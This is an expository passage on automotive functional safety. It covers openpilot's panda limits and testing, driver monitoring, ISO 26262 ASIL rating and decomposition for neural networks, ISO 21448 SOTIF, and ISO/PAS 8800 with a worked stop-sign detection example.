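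openpilot often stays well inside the limits. In its code for Toyota cars, for example, it has asked for no more than 1.5 m/s² of acceleration where panda would permit 2 m/s². A margin like this keeps false alarms rare, because normal driving does not come close to the point at which panda intervenes.

The limit on braking can prevent the car from stopping in time. In the earlier motorway example, with a person 80 m ahead, hard braking would have stopped the car in 56 m, but at 3.5 m/s² it needs 129 m. Even if the network detects the person immediately and requests the maximum braking allowed, the car will still be doing about 18 m/s (66 km/h) when it reaches them. comma.ai's *Limitations* page lists abrupt braking among the situations that openpilot may not handle. The limit also reduces the danger from mistaken braking. The same page warns that openpilot may brake when there is no need,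 and two seconds of braking at 3.5 m/s² slows a car from 30 to 23 m/s in front of whoever is behind. The Ford rules partly make up for the limit on braking by blocking any message that would disable the car's own automatic emergency braking.

### The layer underneath panda

A power-steering motor using its full torque at speed would overpower even an attentive driver pulling hard the other way. openpilot therefore uses only the commands that manufacturers created for driver assistance, and the car's steering controller limits how much torque those commands can produce. Manufacturers develop that controller to ASIL D, the strictest safety level. Panda, which does not meet that standard, adds its own limits to the controller's.

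Some hobbyists have bypassed the lower layer. Many cars have a parking mode with much stronger steering, and a false message that the car is moving at 5 mph can make that mode available on a motorway. When comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, the tester thought the car would flip over. An outside device could try to limit how fast the wheel turns, but it would rely on a steering angle sensor that the manufacturer did not design for such a critical job. So panda's limits are probably best seen as a second check on top of the car's own restrictions on driver-assistance commands, and they would be much weaker without those restrictions.

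### What happens after panda blocks a message

Panda drops a rejected command rather than replacing it with a milder one. One missing message makes little difference because another follows shortly afterwards. If panda keeps rejecting commands, or openpilot crashes and sends none, the steering controller typically stops assisting after its own short timeout. Panda's firmware also returns to silent mode if openpilot's regular signal stops for a few seconds. In each case, the fallback is to end assistance and return control to the driver.

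In its older post, comma.ai justifies this with the principle that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is only true if someone is ready to steer. A car travelling at 30 m/s through a motorway bend with a radius of 900 m needs 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay in its lane. If the steering assistance ends and the wheels straighten, the car accelerates towards the outside of the bend at 1 m/s² relative to the lane. On a straight road, a wrong command for the same curvature would accelerate the car out of its lane at the same rate. Blocking a correct command can therefore leave the driver as little time to react as permitting a wrong one.

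E-Gas has a safer fallback than openpilot because a car that loses engine power slows down gently and the driver can still steer, which is safe in most traffic. Steering has no equivalent "off" position, so openpilot has to rely on a driver to take over.

### How comma.ai tests the code

Panda's rules are short enough to test much more thoroughly than a neural network. The *opendbc* documentation lists an automatic search for common programming errors, a check against MISRA C:2012 (a set of coding rules for critical software) and unit tests for every supported car variant. The unit tests must execute every line of the safety code.

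One of the Ford tests combines each speed from 0 to 40 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m/s, with 100 differences between the two speed sources, for about 8,000 cases in all. It checks that panda withdraws permission if the difference is above 2 m/s and keeps it otherwise. Another test tries acceleration commands on both sides of the limits at intervals of 0.05 m/s² and checks that panda lets through only those within the limits. Nobody could test the driving model like this, because no short rule gives the right curvature for every possible image.

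Tests can execute every line of code and still miss mistakes in it. Mutation testing checks for this by planting errors in the code and seeing whether the tests fail. comma.ai uses it to verify that its MISRA check works. In February 2024, a developer opened an issue in the project requesting mutation testing for the safety-rule tests, and the issue was still open that May.

According to its *Safety* page, comma.ai also tests with simulated software, with real hardware and in vehicles before each release. All of this testing can show that panda enforces its limits correctly, but the software tests cannot show whether a driver can cope with a car that moves 1 m sideways in 0.9 s.

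openpilot's licence lets anyone modify the code, including the monitor. comma.ai tells people who publish their own versions not to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. If they change the safety code, they have to keep the full test suite passing and cannot use the openpilot trademark. The company bans those who break its rules, and their users, from its servers, but it cannot stop them from driving.

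### A permitted command can still be dangerous

Like AUTOSAR's timing checks, E-Gas and panda work without a list of the ways the main software can fail. An engine might produce too much torque because of a programming mistake, a flipped bit or a bad calibration value, and Level 2 reacts to the torque in every case. Openpilot's network might command a swerve because it mistook a tar mark for a lane line, or for no reason anyone can find, and panda limits the swerve either way. Panda's limits are based on what a driver can handle, so comma.ai can retrain the network without changing them.

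Panda, however, has much less to compare a command with than Level 2 does. A pedal sensor measures how much torque the driver wants, but the car's only measurement of the road's direction comes from the camera and network that panda is supposed to guard against. Panda therefore cannot tell a correct command from a wrong one of the same size.

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is driving in the centre of a straight lane 3.5 m wide. It has 0.85 m on each side. If the network steers it to the left with a constant lateral acceleration *a*, it reaches the line after

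t = √(2 × 0.85 / a)

At 1 m/s², an ordinary acceleration for a gentle bend, this is about 1.3 s. A limit that ruled out such an acceleration would make openpilot useless on most roads.

As with the earlier steering fault, the correction has to begin before the car reaches the line. If the driver steers back at 3 m/s², which is a firm correction, the latest moment *s* to start is when the distance already covered and the distance needed to stop the drift add up to 0.85 m:

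½as² + (as)² / (2 × 3) = 0.85

| Lateral acceleration | Car reaches the line after | Driver has to start correcting by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.1 s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |

The last row roughly matches the constant acceleration implied by comma.ai's figure of 1 m in 0.9 s. These times are a little pessimistic because steering takes time to build up. Under the Ford limits, at 20 messages a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s would need nearly 0.6 s to reach a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² and would reach the line after about 1.6 s. But the times assume that the car starts in the middle of the lane, and many drivers do not keep it there.

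Whether these times are long enough depends on the driver and the situation. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts a driver's response time at a fraction of a second in the best case and tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. A driver with both hands on the wheel who feels it turn the wrong way may well correct it in under a second, but one who is looking at the navigation screen probably will not.

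The limits offer even less protection when the network does not command braking when it should. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, panda still permits a steady acceleration of 1 m/s² towards them. To reject that command, a monitor would have to account for the surrounding traffic, as the checks on planned motion in Simplex and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety attempt to do.

### The driver, and the network that watches the driver

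As in any level 2 system, the driver is both monitor and fallback. Nothing else in openpilot's design can detect a pedestrian that the learned model has missed. *Limitations* warns that openpilot may steer unexpectedly and may not steer around pedestrians, stopped vehicles or construction barriers, and it makes the driver responsible in all these cases.

People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so openpilot monitors the driver. A neural network estimates whether the driver is paying attention, using one greyscale image at a time from a driver-facing camera. If the driver seems distracted, openpilot issues increasingly urgent warnings. Drivers who ignore them may be unable to use openpilot for a while, and comma.ai's *What is openpilot?* adds that the system disengages if the driver is distracted. Disengaging is a reasonable way to make a distracted driver look up,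 but by itself it would be a poor fallback for a driver who has fallen asleep at 30 m/s, because it hands the car to the person who has just failed to respond.

Driver monitoring is also much slower than the events it is meant to guard against. If the first warning came after the driver had looked away for three seconds, a wrong steering command after one second would put the car over the line before the warning sounded. Monitoring can make the driver more likely to be attentive when something goes wrong, which is valuable over thousands of hours of driving, but it doesn't help once the car has started to drift.

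In the older post, comma.ai claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and says people can change the driving model freely as long as they leave panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. The claim seems right for panda's limits, but it is too strong for openpilot as a whole. Those limits protect only a driver who reacts in time, and the system's evidence that the driver will react comes largely from a second learned component. The current *Safety* page is more careful and calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient".

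comma.ai acknowledges that this second network cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. The difficult conditions it lists include darkness, a face partly outside the picture, and bright light from oncoming headlights or direct sun. It also lists bright light as a problem for steering and cruise control. A low sun could therefore make the driving network steer badly and prevent the other network from noticing that the driver has looked away. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly independent parts fail together. Panda would still limit how sharply the car turned, but a slow drift out of the lane would pass every check.

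## ISO 26262: requirements on software and the place of learned components

E-Gas uses a small program, developed very strictly, to monitor a large one developed less strictly. ISO 26262 sets the conditions under which a carmaker may rely on this arrangement, so it also affects whether a neural network can be exempt from the strictest development rules if a monitor supervises it. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The first edition appeared in 2011 and the current second edition in 2018.

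ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), it does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system performs without a malfunction. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in a thousand because of the limits of its training may have no fault in the standard's sense. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 address this kind of failure.

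### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. To find its ASILs, engineers list the ways it can malfunction and pair each one with a driving situation. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the three scales on which they rate each pair:

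- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very often).
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), judged by what an average driver could do to avoid the harm.

If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum gives the result.

| Sum of S, E and C | Result |
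|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

A zero on any scale also gives QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one leads to ASIL D and 18 lead to QM. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment as ASIL D, the loss of a front or rear camera as ASIL B, and the failure of both rear lights as ASIL A.

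### Needless braking and missed braking

Suppose the emergency braking system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes fully at 30 m/s with a lorry close behind. Traffic behind is common on a motorway (E4), the crash could kill someone (S3), and the lorry driver may have no chance to stop (C3). The three class numbers add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If the system could only brake briefly and mildly, an engineer might choose S2 and C2 instead, which lowers the sum to 8 and the rating to ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative, because each manufacturer makes its own, but *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also puts some kinds of unwanted braking at D and others at C. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also treats the hazard as serious, on the grounds that the resulting rear-end collisions are neither harmless nor generally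 controllable.

If the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, an attentive driver would brake anyway, so the failure causes harm only if the driver also misses the pedestrian. That combination is rare, so exposure is rated E1. With S3 and C3, the sum is 7, which gives only ASIL A. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) arrived at ASIL A or QM for some scenarios of an automatic evasive manoeuvre, also because exposure was very low, and concluded that these levels could not determine the function's safety goals. This objection seems fair, because an emergency function will always score low on exposure, even when the emergency is deadly.

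The two hazards place conflicting demands on the design. Switching the system off prevents needless braking, but the system then also fails to brake when it should. Since needless braking has the higher ASIL in this example, designers have a reason to make the system brake less readily, which is tolerable while a driver watches the road.

This stops working at level 3. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general, because the person in the car may be unable to take control. Exposure to missed braking rises too, since the car must stop by itself whenever the traffic ahead does. With E4, S3 and C3, missed braking also reaches ASIL D, and no "off" state prevents both hazards.

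### From a safety goal to code and tests

For each hazardous event, engineers write at least one safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without an obstacle ahead". They refine the goal into requirements on functions, then on particular hardware and software, and finally on single units of code. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements above it. Testing proceeds in the opposite order, from units to the complete vehicle, so engineers draw the process as a V.

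For the braking goal, a functional requirement might be that the car brakes hard only if camera and radar both report an object in its path. A technical requirement could add that neither report may be more than 100 ms old. The software requirement would be to withhold the braking request if either report is older than 100 ms. A programmer implements this as a comparison between two numbers, and a tester tries reports that are 99, 100 and 101 ms old. An assessor can follow the chain from the hazard to the comparison and its tests because each requirement defines exactly what the one below it must achieve.

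ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Schildbach gives the ASIL D target as 10 failures per billion hours. Software has no such target, because its errors are mistakes in requirements or code and do not appear at random. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write that the software rules assume the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. Developers find and repair errors but do not have to measure an error rate.

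Perception does not fit ISO 26262 well. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a distance error of at most 1 m. Enough testing will always turn up cases that violate this requirement, and improving the system only makes them rarer. Developers following ISO 26262 are expected to resolve every error they identify, and Werling and colleagues argue that the standard is poorly suited to any remaining uncertainty except random hardware failure.

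### What fits a neural network

A complete requirement is the hardest thing to supply. Salay and Czarnecki point out that an upright shape with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is good evidence of a pedestrian, but someone in a wheelchair does not match that description. Such a definition would also require someone to define "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels.

Even without a complete specification, a learned component can have partial requirements. For example, a pedestrian should be less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall, and shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change whether it contains a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using such rules in training and testing, and also checking them while the car drives. A monitor can reject a detected pedestrian 3 m tall even if nobody has listed the possible causes of that error. But the height rule cannot catch a pedestrian that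 the network misses, because it checks only those the network detects.

Salay and Czarnecki would allow machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot meet the requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs learning, but conventional processing of laser or radar signals can meet the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The second requirement also covers pedestrians, but the car would stop for everything it detects, as in the earlier laser example.

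Engineers can trace requirements for a learned component only as far as its training data. They can link the safety goal to a requirement for training images of pedestrians at night or partly hidden behind cars, and link that requirement to the actual images. They cannot trace it into the trained network, because nobody can identify the weights that make the network recognise a half-hidden person. The images cannot replace a specification either, because they are a finite set of examples in which the cases that matter most for safety are often the rarest.

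Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. A typical network runs the same arithmetic on every image, so one test image may execute nearly all the code but show almost nothing about how the network will process other images. Salay and Czarnecki would also require tests to cover the range of inputs, which is more useful but much harder to define.

Reviews are affected even more, because an engineer can spot a reversed comparison with 100 ms in code but cannot read millions of weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect by weighting each method in the standard according to how strongly it is recommended. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if people can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation nobody can interpret, only 26% of verification methods still apply, compared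 with 97% of testing methods. A network may therefore undergo much of the testing but miss most of the reviews and analyses that should accompany it.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no separate rules for trained weights. The closest match is an annex to Part 6 on configuration and calibration data, the values that engineers load into finished code, such as a torque limit. By analogy, a manufacturer can keep weights under version control, protect them with a checksum and repeat the tests after every change. This analogy is an engineer's inference from the standard, and it is limited because someone can justify the permitted range of a torque limit but cannot do so for a single weight in a large network.

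The rest of the system fits ISO 26262 much better. The processor, the memory, the operating system and the program that runs the network can malfunction in ordinary ways, and the usual methods apply to them. A flipped bit in a stored weight is also an ordinary hardware fault, even if its effect on the output is hard to predict.

### The 2017 count of software methods

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition. They sorted the 34 that applied to single units of software by whether they would work for a learned component. About 40% of the 34 did not apply at all, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a neural network. A walk-through of the code would need adapting. Tests at the boundaries of the input range would work unchanged, as would fault injection,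 which could involve breaking connections in the network or changing weights at random.

It is easy to read too much into the 40% figure, which counts a naming rule the same as a major test method and rests on the judgement of three researchers. A more worrying result is that, among the techniques the standard highly recommends, those that worked unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, so they helped less where the risk was greatest.

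Salay and colleagues identified problems beyond the list of techniques. Drivers may become complacent and stop supervising a good assistance system, which creates a hazard without any malfunction. Training can introduce faults that programmers do not normally make, such as a poor choice of training examples. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard describe the purpose of each technique instead of its details. They also recommended that it not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network replaces the whole chain from sensor data to steering. Retraining such a network can completely rearrange any internal structure an assessor has identified.

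Parts of this analysis are now dated. Products such as openpilot use learning for most of the path from camera to command, despite the analysis's advice against end-to-end learning. The second edition of ISO 26262 was published in December 2018. ISO's list of its main changes includes trucks, buses, motorcycles, semiconductors and references to cybersecurity, but not machine learning. ISO published a separate document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. The 2017 figures are better read as a measure of how far the first edition assumed hand-written code than as an assessment of current practice.

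### How ASIL decomposition works

Decomposition lets engineers meet one demanding requirement with two less demanding ones, or assign the full requirement to one of two elements. They would apply it to needless hard braking at ASIL D as follows.

1. State the original requirement and its level: no hard braking without an obstacle ahead, ASIL D.
2. Assign a requirement to each of two elements, so that either element could satisfy the original by itself.
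3. Choose a permitted pair of levels. For ASIL D these are C and A, B and B, or D and QM.
4. Show that the two elements are sufficiently independent.

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels in every permitted decomposition add up to the original level. ASIL B, for example, can be split into A and A, or B and QM. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, as in QM(D), so that whoever works on the element later knows which safety goal it belongs to.

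The pair of D and QM is the most attractive for a learned component. For example, a camera network developed under QM requests hard braking, and a small program developed to ASIL D blocks the request unless the radar also detects an object. The ASIL D program has to prevent needless braking even if the network makes the worst possible request every time. The word "decomposition" is a little misleading here, because the network has no share in meeting the safety requirement. ISO 26262 requires redundancy and independence, and engineers infer from these general rules that a neural network can be the QM element.

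Using two networks at ASIL B is harder, because each must still be developed to ASIL B, with the problems of specification and review that this involves, and their independence is difficult to show. Schildbach cites studies in which separate teams writing the same program were likely to make the same errors, and networks trained on similar images may likewise fail on the same inputs. Salay and colleagues nevertheless recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal an error. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) mentions earlier work on checking the independence and diversity of such subsystems at runtime. Agreement between two networks is still weak evidence that they are correct if their training data have the same gaps.

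### Freedom from interference and independence

Freedom from interference means that a failure in one element does not spread to a more critical one. Schildbach names three protections against such failures. A memory protection unit stops one program from overwriting another's data, a watchdog checks the timing and order of execution, as in AUTOSAR, and end-to-end protection detects messages damaged in transit between computers. Without these protections, all software on a shared computer has to meet the highest ASIL of any program on it. In the braking example, that would include the neural network.

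Independence is stricter than freedom from interference because it also excludes common-cause failures. Suppose the camera network and the radar check run in separate memory on the same computer and are free from interference. If they share a power supply and it fails, both still stop. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to analyze dependent failures before relying on decomposition.

### When a monitor relieves the network

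In a lane-keeping example from Werling and colleagues, preventing steering torque too strong for the driver to overcome is an ASIL D task, but a limiter like the one in a car's steering controller can do it without perceiving the road. The driver can probably correct any drift within the limits, which Werling and colleagues say usually leaves the lane-keeping function at QM.

Werling and colleagues assign the remaining drift a controllability of C1, but together with E4 and S3 this still adds up to 8, or ASIL B. The QM rating may well be right, but the limiter alone does not justify it. The rating also depends on an engineer judging the likely crash to be less severe or the situation less common.

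For emergency braking, the radar check relieves the camera network of the requirement against needless braking, provided the radar and its software meet ASIL D for that purpose. The check does not prevent missed braking, because if the network fails to request braking for a pedestrian, there is no request for it to approve or block. Letting the radar start braking by itself would help, but the radar could then also brake needlessly.

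A vote among three sensors is a compromise between missing pedestrians and braking needlessly. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes if at least two of its camera, laser and radar detect a pedestrian, so one wrong sensor alone can't cause either error. In their example, the three sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 out of 1,000 pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, the vote would miss about 11 pedestrians in a million. Testing only the finished car would require about 100,000 successful stops without a miss to support the same estimate. This reduction in testing depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is hard to justify in fog or darkness.

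### When the monitor depends on the network

Suppose a manufacturer adds an ASIL D monitor to prevent missed braking. The monitor calculates the time until the car hits each object ahead and brakes if that time is too short. It takes its list of objects from the camera network, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor does not brake for them. This happens even though the monitor's calculation is simple and correct, its requirements are complete and every reviewer can understand the code.

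This arrangement fails the conditions for decomposition. The monitor cannot satisfy the requirement by itself, and an error in the QM element passes into the ASIL D element. Memory protection, watchdogs and checksums do not help, because the wrong list arrives intact and on time. The network's output would also have to meet ASIL D, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the monitor its own sensor and its own way of detecting obstacles. That second path must brake for people without constantly braking for road signs, and it may itself need a learned component. Werling and colleagues conclude that the simple separation used at level 2 fails from level 3 upwards, because the driver no longer handles what the limiter lets through. Every part that detects a dangerous situation or reacts to it, including perception, must then meet strict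 safety requirements.

Schildbach adds that ISO 26262 mostly assumes that a car is safe once a faulty function is switched off. An automated car needs a fallback that can keep driving, and decomposition alone does not provide one.

### The third edition

A third edition of ISO 26262 is under way. Twelve-week ballots opened on 14 October 2026 for drafts of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), which contains guidelines. The 2018 edition remains in force. ISO reviewed and confirmed that edition's software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024.

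The publication date is uncertain. In slides from January 2024, Ward (2025, *Developments in ISO 26262*) considered the last quarter of 2027 likely. The consultancy Omnex gave the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), but its schedule is probably unreliable because it also expected the draft ballot in late 2027, a year after the first ballots opened.

Most public information on the plans for AI is second-hand. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend the annex on configuration and add guidance on training data. These changes would address two of the gaps described above. Ward was more cautious and listed alignment with ISO/PAS 8800 as an open question. In July 2026, Omnex still listed machine learning validation and runtime risk assessment among the gaps for the committees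 to close.

The drafts of Parts 8 and 10 still exclude nominal performance, so a fault-free network that fails to detect a pedestrian will probably remain outside the main scope of ISO 26262. A separate ISO working group on AI in road vehicles began work in June 2026 on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. More detailed rules for learned components may therefore appear in that group's documents before they appear in ISO 26262.

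## ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800: when a model fails without a fault

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers failures that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian without any malfunction. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on what the system can do (ISO, 2022). The specification has a gap if, for example, nobody specified how the car should treat an unusual road sign. A camera that cannot make out a pedestrian more than 60 m away has a performance limit, even though it may be working as its maker intended.

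ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention functions and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It is not meant for airbags or stability control, for which engineers already have methods they trust.

### Triggering conditions

An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a situation exposes it, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake on that stretch of road, perhaps a sign that stands just behind the crest of a hill and so appears to be in the lane.

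An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate output from a single element, such as the camera network, and need not stem from a bug or a hardware fault. It does not always make the whole car behave dangerously. For example, if the camera network misses a pedestrian but the radar detects them, the car can still brake. ISO therefore distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. A monitor with its own sensor is meant to turn single-point insufficiencies into multiple-point ones.

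One of ISO's examples is a level 2 highway system with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if the system chooses a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect the inattention. But a single triggering condition, such as the low sun in the openpilot example, may cause both the wrong path and the missed detection.

ISO 21448 also widens J3016's definition of a fallback, which does not clearly cover a network that overlooks a pedestrian on an ordinary road. Under ISO 21448, a fallback can also follow the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. This wider definition covers the missed pedestrian, provided that something in the car detects the miss.

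### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. They then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

Developers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the sensor or the algorithm, restricting the function (for example, by making it unavailable in heavy fog) or handing control to the driver. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long road tests, simulations and analysis of the system's weak points. Each scenario they find becomes a known one, which they can then address.

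This search never proves that no unsafe scenarios remain. ASAM, an association that publishes standards for vehicle testing and simulation, describes a more modest goal in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. The car has to behave safely in known scenarios, and the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones has to be "sufficiently low".

The manufacturer decides what is sufficient by setting an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X km. It also sets a validation target to show that the car meets the criterion, such as a Y-hour endurance run without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples give no values for X and Y.

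Suppose the criterion is at most one needless hard braking per 100,000 hours. If such events occur at random with a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate above the limit with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough for this chance to fall to 5% at the limit:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ = 300,000 hours

A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 125 days, or 300,000 hours of driving in total. If one car braked needlessly once during the test, the total would rise to about 474,000 hours.

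This kind of evidence covers scenarios that nobody has identified, because the test cars can encounter them anyway. But it only puts an upper bound on their combined rate. A hazardous scenario that arises once in a million hours has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test, and a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would meet it about once a day. The result also applies only to the software version tested and to roads and weather like those in the test. After retraining the network, the manufacturer needs a new argument for why the old hours should still count.

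A manufacturer can use ISO 21448 to claim that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare, but not that there are none, and the manufacturer cannot tell which ones remain. This is a good reason to add a monitor whose check does not depend on the scenario, such as a radar-based system that brakes for any solid object in the car's path.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full International Standard and can therefore come out sooner. The specification covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

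ISO/PAS 8800 is in some respects wider in scope than ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the situation. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimize performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. If a carmaker relies for safety on a second neural network that checks whether images resemble the training data, that network needs its own safety requirements, data and tests under the standard. A short hand-written monitor would normally be covered by ISO 26262 instead, because components without an AI model fall outside ISO/PAS 8800, according to Jama Software (2025), which sells software for managing requirements. This gives designers an incentive to keep monitors simple.

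ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still govern vehicle-level hazard analysis. The AI system's developers receive safety requirements from that analysis, turn them into more detailed requirements for the model, and report back any that the model cannot meet.

They also have to trace output insufficiencies to their causes, which Jama Software groups into data, design and requirements. In an example from the certification company UL Solutions, an incomplete specification leaves a class of animal out of the training data, and the network fails to detect one on the road. The animal's presence is the triggering condition. A monitor might prevent a collision, but the lasting fix is to correct the specification and collect the missing images.

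All this work contributes to an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI system is safe enough for its use in a particular car. Smaller claims support this main claim, and evidence such as test results supports the smaller claims.

### Requirements, examples and guidance

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Those most relevant to supervision leave much for the manufacturer to decide.

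| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each one to a vehicle-level need or a cause of insufficiencies | The numerical limits |
| Architecture | Define sufficient measures against AI errors and argue that they are effective | Whether to use a monitor, redundancy or better training |
| Data | Analyse the datasets for gaps that could affect safety, and specify countermeasures | How much data is enough |
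| Testing | Set pass/fail criteria for every test case | The criteria |
| Operation | Identify requirements that support safety while the system is in use | Which checks and which fallback |

Runtime monitors, redundant channels and particular fallbacks appear as options, and none of the requirements that Hawkins restates calls for them. The August 2024 ISO draft has an annex on architectural and development measures, with entries on redundancy, out-of-distribution data, calibrating confidence scores and monitoring a changing environment. The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can claim conformity without adopting any of these measures.

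Monitoring after release is a separate activity with its own clause. It includes collecting data from cars on the road, evaluating new risks, periodically reviewing the assurance argument and, if necessary, retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. Fleet data collected over a winter could show that a detector often misses people in thick coats. Like data on drift, however, it arrives too late to help with the frame the car is processing.

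One of the design-phase objectives Hawkins lists connects the two kinds of monitoring. It is to find architectural measures against insufficiencies discovered only after deployment. For instance, a carmaker could build in a way to disable the function in snow, so that it can act on the finding about coats before it has a better network.

### From missed stop signs to a score for the model

Hawkins wrote his example for BSI, the British standards body. It concerns a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images for an automated car. He focuses on stop signs and derives the requirements in several steps.

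1. The hazard is that the car fails to stop at a stop sign. A vehicle safety analysis determines how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. They consider the camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts. The resulting requirement is that the network detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m.
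4. They translate this requirement, together with limits on false detections and on errors in position, into a score that developers can measure: a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90.

Hawkins does not give the number of missed signs from the first step, so readers cannot check whether 95% is enough. For example, if the car meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one per 100,000 miles, it can miss only one sign in 5,000.

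A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 67 m to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s². If the network can first detect the sign at 80 m, the car has 13 m, or about 0.67 s, before it must brake. A camera at 30 frames a second captures 20 frames in that time. If the decision software needs 10 detections and the network independently misses the sign in each frame with a probability of 5%, the chance of fewer than 10 detections is below one in a billion.

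But the frames are not independent, because an overhanging branch or a faded sign affects all 20. A network that detected 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth would also achieve 95%, but would miss 250 times as many signs as the limit allows. Hawkins has the system architect specify how many detections each sign needs, which helps, but the tests also have to count misses sign by sign.

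The requirement on false detections has a similar problem. It requires that the network not detect an absent stop sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which probably means that at least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections. At 30 frames a second, that allows a false detection about every three seconds, so the car must not brake because of a detection in a single frame.

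The final step also loses information. The mAP score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Developers measure fit as the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign 80 m away fills a box 20 pixels square, and the network draws a box 18 pixels square with the same centre. The fit is 324/400, or 0.81, which is above the common pass mark of 0.5. But if the car judges distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign 89 m away, and Hawkins requires a position within 1.2 m of the true one.

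Hawkins recognizes that developers have to justify the link between the mAP score and the distance. He would have them show that a box bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. For safety, it is more important to show the reverse, that every box that puts the sign in the wrong place counts as an error in the score.

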